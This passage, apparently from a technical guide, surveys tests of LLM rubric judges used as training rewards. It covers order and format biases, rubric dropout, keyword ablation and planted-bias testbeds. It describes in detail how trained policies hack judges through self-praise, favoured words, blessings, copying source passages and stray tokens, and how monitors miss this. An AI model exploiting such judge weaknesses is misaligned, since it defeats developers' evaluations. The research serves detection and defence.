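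Reducing the scale to two options did not remove the bias either, and for five of the six judges the bias was stronger with two options than with three. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's bias was equivalent to choosing its favoured position about 59% of the time instead of 50%. This is some evidence against met-or-not-met verdicts, which otherwise look more stable than graded scores. But the two options were descriptions taken from a longer scale, presumably its two ends, so neither fitted a middling answer. A judge deciding whether an answer mentions fever has an easier choice and probably relies less on position.

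Order matters for training mainly when it changes which answer wins. In three of the datasets, each prompt has four candidate answers. Xu and colleagues ranked them once by their average score over the ten balanced orderings and once by their average over ten runs in the usual order. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall position preference, changed its top answer on 21% to 38%, because its preferences on individual answers cancel out in the average but still affect the ranking. Some of the changes are probably just broken ties. At temperature zero, repeated runs in one order nearly always give the same whole number, so several of the four answers will often share the top score, while averages over ten orderings seldom tie.

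Judging with ten orderings costs ten times as much as judging with one, but fewer are usually enough. Averaging over ten raised the correlation with human ratings, and three orderings achieved 70% of that gain and five achieved 87%. Ten readings in the same order achieved only 8%, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones, so three to five random orderings are a sensible start for a re-scoring test. A developer who wants a stable difference of gains may need more, because these percentages measure agreement with human ratings.

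### Shuffling the criteria

The order of the criteria has a separate effect. Xu and colleagues had the judges score all six HANNA criteria, or all four SummEval criteria, in one call, and rotated the list in the same balanced way. In 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the criterion's position detectably affected its score. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. Xu and colleagues asked the judges for scores without explanations, so the effect may be smaller in a judge that explains each score.

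Like any bias of the judge, the order effect influences training only if it differs between answers to the same question. Xu and colleagues trained no policies, so their study doesn't show how much of the effect a policy would pick up. A developer can reshuffle the criteria at every training step so that training doesn't consistently reward the bias of any one order. All the answers in a group should be scored with the criteria in the same order, or the order effect will add noise to their advantages.

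A judge that compares two answers can also be affected by their order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the score of one such judge, RRM-7B, went from 75.8 to 29.6 on an instruction-following benchmark when the order of the answers changed. The paper's own judge stayed stable, and its training randomised the order of the answers when collecting rewards.

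### One call or many

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint judging on a much longer list of 57 rules. The rules were simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six judges decided whether the assistant's replies in 500 scenarios broke the rules. In one condition, the judge saw one rule per call. In the other, it saw all 57 and gave a verdict on each, then an overall verdict.

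The project page of Liao and colleagues describes a user who feels "a bit buzzed" and asks about taking over from a drunker driver. The assistant says to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but when it was given all 57 rules, it described the same reply as encouraging safe behaviour and found no violation.

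The judges interpreted individual rules differently when other rules surrounded them. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in how often the judge found a violation, and almost all the changes were towards leniency. Errors in combining the verdicts cannot explain this, because the overall verdict nearly always matched the 57 individual verdicts from the same call.

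Liao and colleagues call the mismatch *multi-rule inconsistency*. They count a "yes" (violation) as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A judge is inconsistent on scenario $s$ if

$$Y_C(s)\neq\max_{i} Y_{c_i}(s),$$

where $Y_C$ is its overall verdict on the complete ruleset $C$ and $Y_{c_i}$ is its verdict on rule $c_i$ in a separate call. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

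Part of that growth may come from taking the maximum, which reaches 1 as soon as a single separate call finds a violation. If each call raised a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, 57 calls would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of harmless scenarios. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so the leniency is real, but the inconsistency rate doesn't measure how often the joint call misses genuine violations.

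The lenient verdict may also be the better one. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", and a judge whose prompt also includes rules on brevity can reasonably excuse a plain answer. Courts likewise read a statute as a whole. The shift is more worrying for the rules that the Model Spec ranks highest, such as the rule to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, which the judges also applied less strictly in the joint call.

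Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B for overall verdicts that matched its separate verdicts on the rules, which reduced its inconsistency on held-out scenarios from 0.709 to 0.375. Rewriting the ruleset to state priorities and exemptions also helped. Two revised versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios newly consistent and 4.0% newly inconsistent. Liao and colleagues did not test how any of these changes affects a policy trained on the judge's scores.

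Most training rubrics have fewer than 57 rules, but the effect appears there too. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of HealthBench criteria whether it judged them jointly in one call or in separate calls. Only 36% of the answers kept all their verdicts, because the disagreements were spread across many answers. Repeated evaluations with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time, so noise was not the main cause. The changes went in both directions, and in one example the joint call raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 but lowered the factual support score from 3 to 2. Yu and colleagues trained judges to bring their joint verdicts closer to their separate ones, though Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell slightly as its consistency rose.

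There is some evidence that judges are more accurate when they assess each criterion in a separate call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and a single call for the whole checklist against reference labels, letting the judges reason before each verdict. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, was 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with a single call. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. However, the way the benchmark was built favours separate calls. Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed while reading the whole checklist, and labelled most of them by the judges' agreement in a second round that took one criterion at a time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary criteria.

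In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language-model judges on nine sets of answers with human labels, both with all criteria in one call and with a separate call for each criterion. The choice changed individual accuracy figures but none of their main conclusions. They still prefer separate calls to guard against halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion improves the verdicts on others. The training method in *SIGMA* (2026) also uses separate calls, so that a verdict cannot depend on how many other criteria the answer satisfies. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises far less than that.

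### The format of the verdict

Whether the prompt asks for a number or a label can also change the result. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but when asked for a yes-or-no label, it answered "No". The contradiction is mild because 3 is the middle of the scale, but a reward based on the label would have been zero.

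To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues traced the internal connections that carry a judgement in five open-weight models. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that called for different ratings. Then they replaced connections in one run with those from the other, most important first, to see how many it took to bring the rating across. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer accounted for nearly all of the difference.

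Feldhus and colleagues repeated the tracing with yes-or-no and similar labels instead of ratings. Ratings and labels shared a pathway in the middle and late layers, which then split into a separate branch for each format. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, for example, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, nine served only ratings and five only labels. They conclude that the model forms one judgement and that the inconsistency arises in the branches that turn it into a number or a word.

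If rubric judges work the same way, changing the format can change a score without changing the judge's assessment of the answer. The tasks in this study were mostly short, single judgements, so applying the result to long rubrics is a guess. Still, it suggests caution when a re-scoring test switches from a graded score to met-or-not-met verdicts, because a smaller gain after the switch may come from the judge's output stage rather than from what the policy learned.

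### Separating the judge's habits from the policy's

The difference of gains cancels any order effect that is the same for both policies, but it doesn't cancel leniency, which raises scores more for whichever policy fails more criteria.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the base policy's answers meet 50% of the criteria and the trained policy's meet 80%, and that the judge scores both correctly when it checks each criterion in a separate call. When it checks all the criteria in one call, it marks 40% of the unmet ones as met, whichever policy wrote the answer.

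| | Base | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Joint call | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The gain is 0.12 smaller in the joint call, even though the policy has exploited nothing. A developer who trained with separate calls and then merged them would wrongly suspect the policy of exploiting the judge.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the developer trained with the joint call, and the policy learned a polished style that makes the judge excuse 80% of its failures instead of 40%. The trained policy's score in the joint call is then 0.96, a gain of 0.26. Splitting the rubric still shows a larger gain, 0.30, so the policy appears to pass.

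Control answers of known quality can catch both mistakes. If the judge excuses 40% of failures in the joint call, every true difference shrinks to 60% of its size, including the gap between good and faulty controls. A true gain of 0.30 should then appear as 0.18. A measured gain of 0.18 means the policy's answers get no extra leniency, whereas 0.26 is a sign that they get more than other answers do.

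With that correction, and with a change larger than repeated scoring produces, the tests support the following readings.

| Change | If the gain holds | If the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the criteria | It does not depend on the training order | Some answers profit from that order, perhaps by doing well on the criterion the judge reads first |
| Rotate the score options | A preference for one place in the list did not produce it | Trained answers more often leave the judge undecided, so that position settles the score |
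| Split one call into many | It does not depend on criteria influencing one another | Credit for one criterion was spilling over to others |
| Merge many calls into one | It survives when the judge sees the criteria together | The judge was passing passages singly that it rejects when it sees the whole rubric |

The right-hand column gives the most likely explanations, but a developer would need to read the affected answers to confirm them. A gain that holds under all four changes could still come from errors that the judge model makes regardless of the order of the criteria or the number of calls.

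### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues made the rubric less predictable for the policy by removing random criteria from the reward during training. They call this method Rubric Dropout.

1. The judge grades an answer on every criterion in one call, as usual.
2. For each question, the program drops a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
3. It computes the reward from the remaining criteria:

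$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it drops it, and the weights $w_k$ and verdicts $g_k$ are as before.

4. All sixteen answers to the question share the same selection, so that their rewards remain comparable. The next training step draws a new one.

Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The judge prompt does not change either, so criteria can still influence one another's verdicts.

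Randomly dropping criteria favours the same answers as the full rubric on average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it adds noise. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 weighted points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5, the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The second answer's lead also averages 2, but its standard deviation is 1. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gives the policy a less reliable signal than an improvement across the rubric. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

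Dropping criteria independently works less well when a rubric repeats itself. One of the medical rubrics has three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. At $f=0.5$, independent dropping removes all three only about one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one remains and rewards the same sentence. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar text in advance and drops each group as a unit, so all three are removed about half the time.

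GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's average scores for the eight-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600, on HealthBench-Hard and on 368 held-out questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research fields.

| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
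| ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to a policy's best score during training. It mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On ResearchQA, the policy trained without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the one with 50% dropout fell 16.4. Late in training, every ResearchQA answer from the policy without dropout ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

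At step 600, the training judge passed 89.5% of the ResearchQA criteria without dropout and 88.3% with 50% dropout, while the reference judge passed 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. A developer who had only the training judge's scores would have had no reason to prefer dropout.

Across three model sizes, two benchmarks and two dropout fractions, the reference score rose in eleven of twelve comparisons and stayed level in the other. For the largest model, block dropout added 0.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which Yang and colleagues tried only on the medical data, did slightly worse than dropping none. A rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most also did slightly worse than dropping none.

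Nearly all these results come from one training run per setting, and the one setting that Yang and colleagues repeated gave inconsistent results. With the four-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, 50% dropout first scored 26.2 against 23.2 without dropout, the largest gain on that benchmark, but the second dropout run scored only 23.1. Block dropout trailed 50% dropout by 25.1 to 26.2 in the first pair of runs and led by 25.9 to 23.1 in the second. Gains of one to three points on HealthBench-Hard are therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The gains of six to seven points on ResearchQA are more convincing, especially because both dropout fractions produced them.

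Retraining with dropout is informative mainly when it improves results under the reference judge. An improvement suggests that the original policy's habits depended on earning reward from the same criteria at every step. If dropout makes no difference, the policy may have learned the standard, or it may be exploiting an error that the judge makes on most criteria, which would earn reward whichever criteria remain. The drop of 16.4 points with half the criteria removed suggests that the ResearchQA policy could still exploit errors of that kind.

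## Removing, replacing and reversing words in the judge prompt

When a re-scoring test changes the words of a rubric, the expected result depends on how the edit affects the meaning. If the edit preserves a criterion's meaning, the score should stay the same. If it removes the criterion, that criterion should no longer affect scores. If it reverses the criterion's meaning, the verdict should reverse too.

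### One criterion under four edits

The headache rubric gives three points to an answer that "names warning signs to watch for, such as fever or confusion". *Keyword ablation* means deleting or replacing a word in such a criterion to see how much the score depends on that word.

| Edit | New wording | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a keyword | names signs to watch for, such as fever or confusion | verdict stays |
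| Paraphrase | lists symptoms that should worry the user, such as fever or confusion | verdict stays |
| Remove the criterion | none | answers no longer gain or lose by it |
| Reverse the criterion | names no warning signs to watch for | verdict flips |

The effect on the reward is easy to work out for the four answers in the earlier example, where only B and C name warning signs.

| Answer | Original, or keyword deleted | Criterion removed | Criterion reversed |
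|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

A and C differ only on warning signs, so removing that criterion makes them tie, and reversing it puts C 0.3 behind A instead of 0.3 ahead. Removal also reduces the total available from 10 points to 7, which slightly changes the other scores, so the developer should look at the differences between answers. To check a reversal, the developer can also change the weight from +3 to −3. The reward formula then gives every answer its original score, so any remaining difference comes from the judge.

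The researcher can also make the matching edit to the answer and leave the judge prompt unchanged. Suppose the trained policy writes the heading "Warning signs" with only a vague line about other symptoms under it, and the judge marks the criterion as met. The researcher changes the heading to "What to look out for" and scores the answer again. If the verdict changes to "not met", the judge had given credit for the phrase. Answer C names fever and confusion, so the same replacement there should not change the verdict, but deleting those two symptoms should change it to "not met".

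Editing both the criterion and the answer can also show whether the policy has learned the rubric's wording or a quirk of the judge model. If the judge passes the heading because it repeats the criterion's words, changing the phrase in only one of them breaks the match, and using the same new phrase in both restores it. If the judge instead favours "warning signs" in any answer, only rewording the answer makes a difference.

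Layout should be tested in the same way as vocabulary. In a study also called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judge models and found style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose, and position bias of at most 0.04. A researcher who replaces a policy's favourite words but leaves its headings and bullets in place may miss the larger effect.

### Reversing the criterion

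Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) tried the reversal on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They kept each conversation and answer fixed, had Mistral-7B rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite, and checked the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then scored the answers under both versions. It reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases when the answers came from a Gemma model and in 32.2% when they came from a LLaMA model. A judge that decided every verdict by a fair coin toss would reverse 50% of them on average.

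Changing the answer instead did not produce a much better result. For each of 500 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge gave both expected verdicts for only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs.

Some of the verdicts that didn't flip may be correct. The exact negation of "recommends emergency care" is "does not recommend emergency care", but a rewriting model may well produce "advises against emergency care". An answer that discusses only painkillers fails both that version and the original, so the judge is right to return the same verdict. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may have contributed to their results for the edited answers. They also used only one small judge. Still, construction errors would have to affect most of the pairs to explain flip rates this low.

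Keyword ablation is uninterpretable when the judge keeps most of its verdicts under a reversed criterion. Suppose a developer deletes "warning" from the criterion and 95% of the verdicts stay the same. If the judge reliably flips its verdicts when the criterion is reversed, this stability is good evidence that they don't depend on the word. But the judge in this experiment kept 83.2% of its verdicts on Gemma's answers when the criterion was reversed, so it would probably keep most of them after the deletion of one word, whatever the policy had learned. The gain from training would also stay about the same, so the difference of gains would be near zero and the policy would appear to have passed.

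Verdicts that do change are no easier to interpret. If deleting a word flips 10% of verdicts and reversing the criterion flips 17%, the deletion has more than half the effect of the reversal. The 10% is then better evidence of the judge's sensitivity to wording than of the policy's reliance on the word.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer or the conversation. The classifiers did better than chance, scoring above 0.8 in some cases. They can do this even if the judge makes no mistakes, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, a criterion that demands a specific drug dose will fail more often than one that asks for plain language. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, which is why they ran the reversals.

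The reversal test should come first, with exact negations on a sample of the criteria, because keyword ablation is worth interpreting only for criteria on which most verdicts flip.

### Rewrites that people have certified as equivalent

The most careful check that a rewrite preserves the meaning comes from Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read a record of what an AI agent did, together with a set of safety rules, and return "safe" or "unsafe". (The "policy" in the title means these rules, not a model in training.)

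They used three kinds of rewrite that should not affect any verdict:

- changes of syntax, such as active to passive voice
- changes of vocabulary at the same strength, such as "must not" to "is prohibited from"
- moving the exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front

Three annotators certified that each rewrite preserved six features of the rule: how strongly it binds, what it covers, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, what happens by default, and how much risk it tolerates. Most of these also apply to rubrics. For example, under the judge instructions used by Mahmoud and colleagues, dropping "such as" from the headache criterion would change what it covers, so this seemingly cosmetic edit would fail certification.

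Weng and colleagues tested four small commercial models, one on 500 agent records and the others on subsets. To account for noise, they ran the identical prompt three times at temperature zero and subtracted the rate at which the runs disagreed from the rate at which rewrites flipped verdicts. Certified rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this noise. Moving the exceptions caused the most flips in three of the four models.

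The control replaced strict rules with lenient ones covering the same risks, for example changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should. Even the smallest effect of this switch is more than three times the largest excess from a certified rewrite, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Unlike the judge Bagaria and colleagues tested, these judges follow the rules they are given, so their remaining sensitivity to wording is meaningful.

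Half of the 300 records from one benchmark were ambiguous, meaning that human labels differed between a strict and a lenient reading. Flips on these records are less worrying, but 18% to 43% of all flips occurred on clear records under certified rewrites. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, the figure was 31%, but many of those flips are presumably ordinary noise, because the model showed no excess of flips over repeated runs.

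Certifying rewrites takes a lot of labour, and the training set that Gunjal and colleagues built has at least about 280,000 criteria, so a developer can certify rewrites for only a sample. The fixed instructions around the rubric are a better target because they are short and affect every verdict.

### Removing a criterion

Removing a whole criterion should have a larger effect than rewording it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports about security faults in invented computer networks. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew which of the 72 reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion.

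| Rubric | Checklist | One paragraph | Each criterion scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten criteria | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written criteria | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The figures are the shares of correct reports that passed. Every flawed report failed under both rubrics. Changing the presentation and switching the judge among three Claude models each moved the pass rate by a few points, while changing the criteria moved it by about 90. The model-written rubric included requirements that weren't in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

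The size of the effect depends on the all-or-nothing rule. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct reports pass all ten. With another model-written rubric, three rounds of rewording left the share of correct reports that passed at 5.6%. The share rose to 69.4% when Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed criterion. Training rewards are usually weighted averages, in which removing one of ten equally weighted criteria can change a score by at most 0.1.

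Removing a criterion doesn't always remove its influence, because another criterion may ask for the same thing. Asgari and colleagues have a neat way to measure this under the all-or-nothing rule. If a set of criteria $F_i$ fails report $i$, each criterion in the set gets an equal share of the responsibility:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{|F_i|}\quad\text{for } j\in F_i,\qquad \phi_j=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

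The Shapley value is a standard rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Removing criterion $j$ changes the verdict only when $j$ was the only criterion the report failed. When a model revised the rubrics without human labels, it deleted 186 criteria, of which 78 had caught a fault that no other criterion caught and only 2 had ever failed a correct report. A developer who lets a model simplify the rubric for an ablation test may therefore change the standard along with the wording.

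A stronger removal test is to retrain the model without the criterion in the reward. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained a model on problems with checkable answers, then repeated the training with a reward for format only. When scored on its single most likely answer to each of 300 test problems, the model trained for correctness got 78.7% right, the format-only model 63.7% and the untrained model 67.3%. But when scores were averaged over eight sampled answers, format-only training raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, apparently largely because the model had learned to write its final answer where the scorer looked for it. A score can therefore improve even when the criterion it was supposed to reflect has been removed entirely from the reward.

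### Planting a known bias

In most training runs nobody knows which words the policy has learned to use, so nobody can say whether an ablation gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) in which the answer is known. Its reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b_{\text{target}}.$$

An ordinary rubric judge supplies $J_{\text{unbiased}}$. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and sets $b_{\text{target}}$ to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers therefore control the earlier split of a score into quality and bias. Subtracting the bonus is a perfect ablation because it removes one feature's influence and changes nothing else.

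The policy was Qwen3-4B, both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the prompts came either from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or from HealthBench. Wang and colleagues planted four biases:

- lexical, a preference for certain words, such as the "empower" family on VerInstruct and a "feel free" closing line on HealthBench
- format, a preference for answers built in three parts
- tone, a preference for blessings and reassuring closing phrases
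- self-praise, a preference for answers that commend themselves

The clean score $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ still has any biases the ordinary judge has. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To say when hacking began, they combined two signals and proceeded as follows.

1. At each training step, compute the average gap between the biased and clean scores. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five has the feature.
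2. Among answers with a biased score of at least 0.99, use fixed text patterns to find the share that show the shortcut. Skip steps with fewer than 20 such answers.
3. Smooth both signals over five steps.
4. Find the earliest step at which the gap reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the share reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. This gives twelve candidate steps, one for each pair of thresholds.
5. Take the most common candidate as the onset, and report the earliest and latest as its range.

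The share in step 2 overstates how common the shortcut is, because the bonus lets an answer with a clean score of just 0.49 into the high-scoring group. Requiring a gap across all answers guards against this.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
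| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Self-praise has a ratio of 0.53, so its odds of appearing in a successful answer are about half those in an unsuccessful one. Within each set of prompts, the biases with lower ratios took longer to appear. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner.

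Six runs are weak evidence for that rule. Larger bonuses also made the HealthBench lexical bias appear sooner, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once the policy had found a bias, the frequency of the rewarded feature usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, whose frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. So the format spread slowly mainly because it was hard for the model to produce.

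### Where no hacking appeared

The policy did not learn the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in their settings for the policy to discover. That is plausible because the advantages come from comparing answers within a group. With sixteen answers per question, a feature that occurs once in a thousand answers appears in about 1.6% of groups, and it cannot affect the advantages in the rest. A feature that occurs once in ten answers appears in 81% of groups.

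In these two runs the policy passed even though the judge was biased, so a negative result does not rule out a biased judge. A developer who trained for longer, or started from a model that wrote more blessings, might have got a different outcome from the same judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict the outcome before training begins by auditing each judge in the configuration it will have in training.

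### What the planted biases did to quality

The last column of the table shows how reward hacking affected benchmark scores. The VerInstruct policies were tested on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, where the untrained model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. All three hacking policies scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The lexical and tone policies scored slightly above the untrained model, so they had learned something useful as well as hacking the reward. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, although it appeared last.

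The damage did not always show up in scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's own judge shares some of the same preferences, which would make the two evaluations less independent than they appear, a problem of judge circularity.

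### Finding the shortcut in the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches for the shortcut without being given a description of it. The agent reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a training run, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs, and narrows down the training step at which the feature's frequency began to increase rapidly.

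Its best version estimated when hacking began with a total error of 120 steps across the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors, which checked a fixed sample of steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

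For someone planning an ablation, it matters more whether the agent names the right feature. On VerInstruct it found the "empower" words unaided. On HealthBench one version dated the self-praise to within a step but labelled it a format template, and described the tone bias as growing length. A developer who followed those labels would have edited the wrong feature and might have concluded that the policy did not have the bias.

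### Training on word counts

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained retrieval-augmented generators, which answer questions from passages supplied by a search, using a reward based only on surface features. Judges for such systems often work without a reference answer and check, for example, whether the passages support what the model wrote. Nagori instead rewarded the models for simple lexical proxies for those criteria, such as word overlap between the answer and the passages.

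The policies learned to copy text from the passages. When only answers that the policy stated itself were counted, average accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge that checks only whether the passages support the text would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

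Penalizing bad formatting, a standard remedy, increased the copying of sentences from papers. In a controlled comparison with six matched seeds, the copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with a cleaning step alone. Perhaps copying was a safe way to avoid the penalty, since a sentence from a paper contains none of the clutter that the penalty targets. The penalty in effect removed one surface feature from the reward, and the policy switched to another.

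*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found the same kind of shift with a penalty on copying itself. The policy copied much less, but 67.4% of its output was vacuous, and it declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. An ablation that tested only for copying would have suggested that the problem was fixed.

Nagori also reports that RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used judge-based score, returned no value for 28% to 41% of the answers from heavily copying policies, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Averages over the scored answers therefore compare different sets of questions, so a re-scoring test should record how many answers got no score. Nagori found some gaming harmless, because policies that repeated the question inside tags kept their accuracy. Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but a policy that answered first and copied afterwards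 only cluttered its output.

Policies trained this way could serve as controls for a keyword ablation, as could policies with planted biases. *Better Call Reward* (2026) provides an especially clear example because its reward counts citations, legal terms and words but ignores whether the answer is correct.

### Words nobody thought to test

Keyword ablation finds only the words that someone thought to test. The obvious candidates are the rubric's own phrases and words already suspected of raising scores, such as "comprehensive" or "evidence-based", but the policy may have learned to use something else. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores inserted stray non-English tokens into its short stories. One sentence about a reporter who covers small-town oddities breaks off into a string of symbols that nobody would have thought to test.

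Training logs are a better guide than intuition to which words to replace first. A developer can count the words and phrases that became more common during training, especially among high-scoring answers, and start with those. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests finding other candidates by optimising a written prompt against the same reward and reading the result. The optimised prompt may state in plain words a trick that reinforcement learning would hide in the model's parameters. The trained policy may not have found the same tricks, though, so the prompt's instructions are candidates for ablation and do not establish what the policy learned.

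## Comparing the policy's behaviour across environments

The tests so far change the scoring. A developer can also keep the trained policy and change its *environment*, which is everything around it during a task: the question, the instructions, any tools, and the people or programs that reply. A test environment is useful if a policy that meets the judge's standard would behave differently in it from a policy that merely pleases the judge.

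### The coin at the end of the level

This kind of test is modelled on an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

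This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In the new environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. The training levels were generated by a program and varied widely, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end. New questions have the same weakness in rubric training if the judge rewards the same shortcut on all of them.

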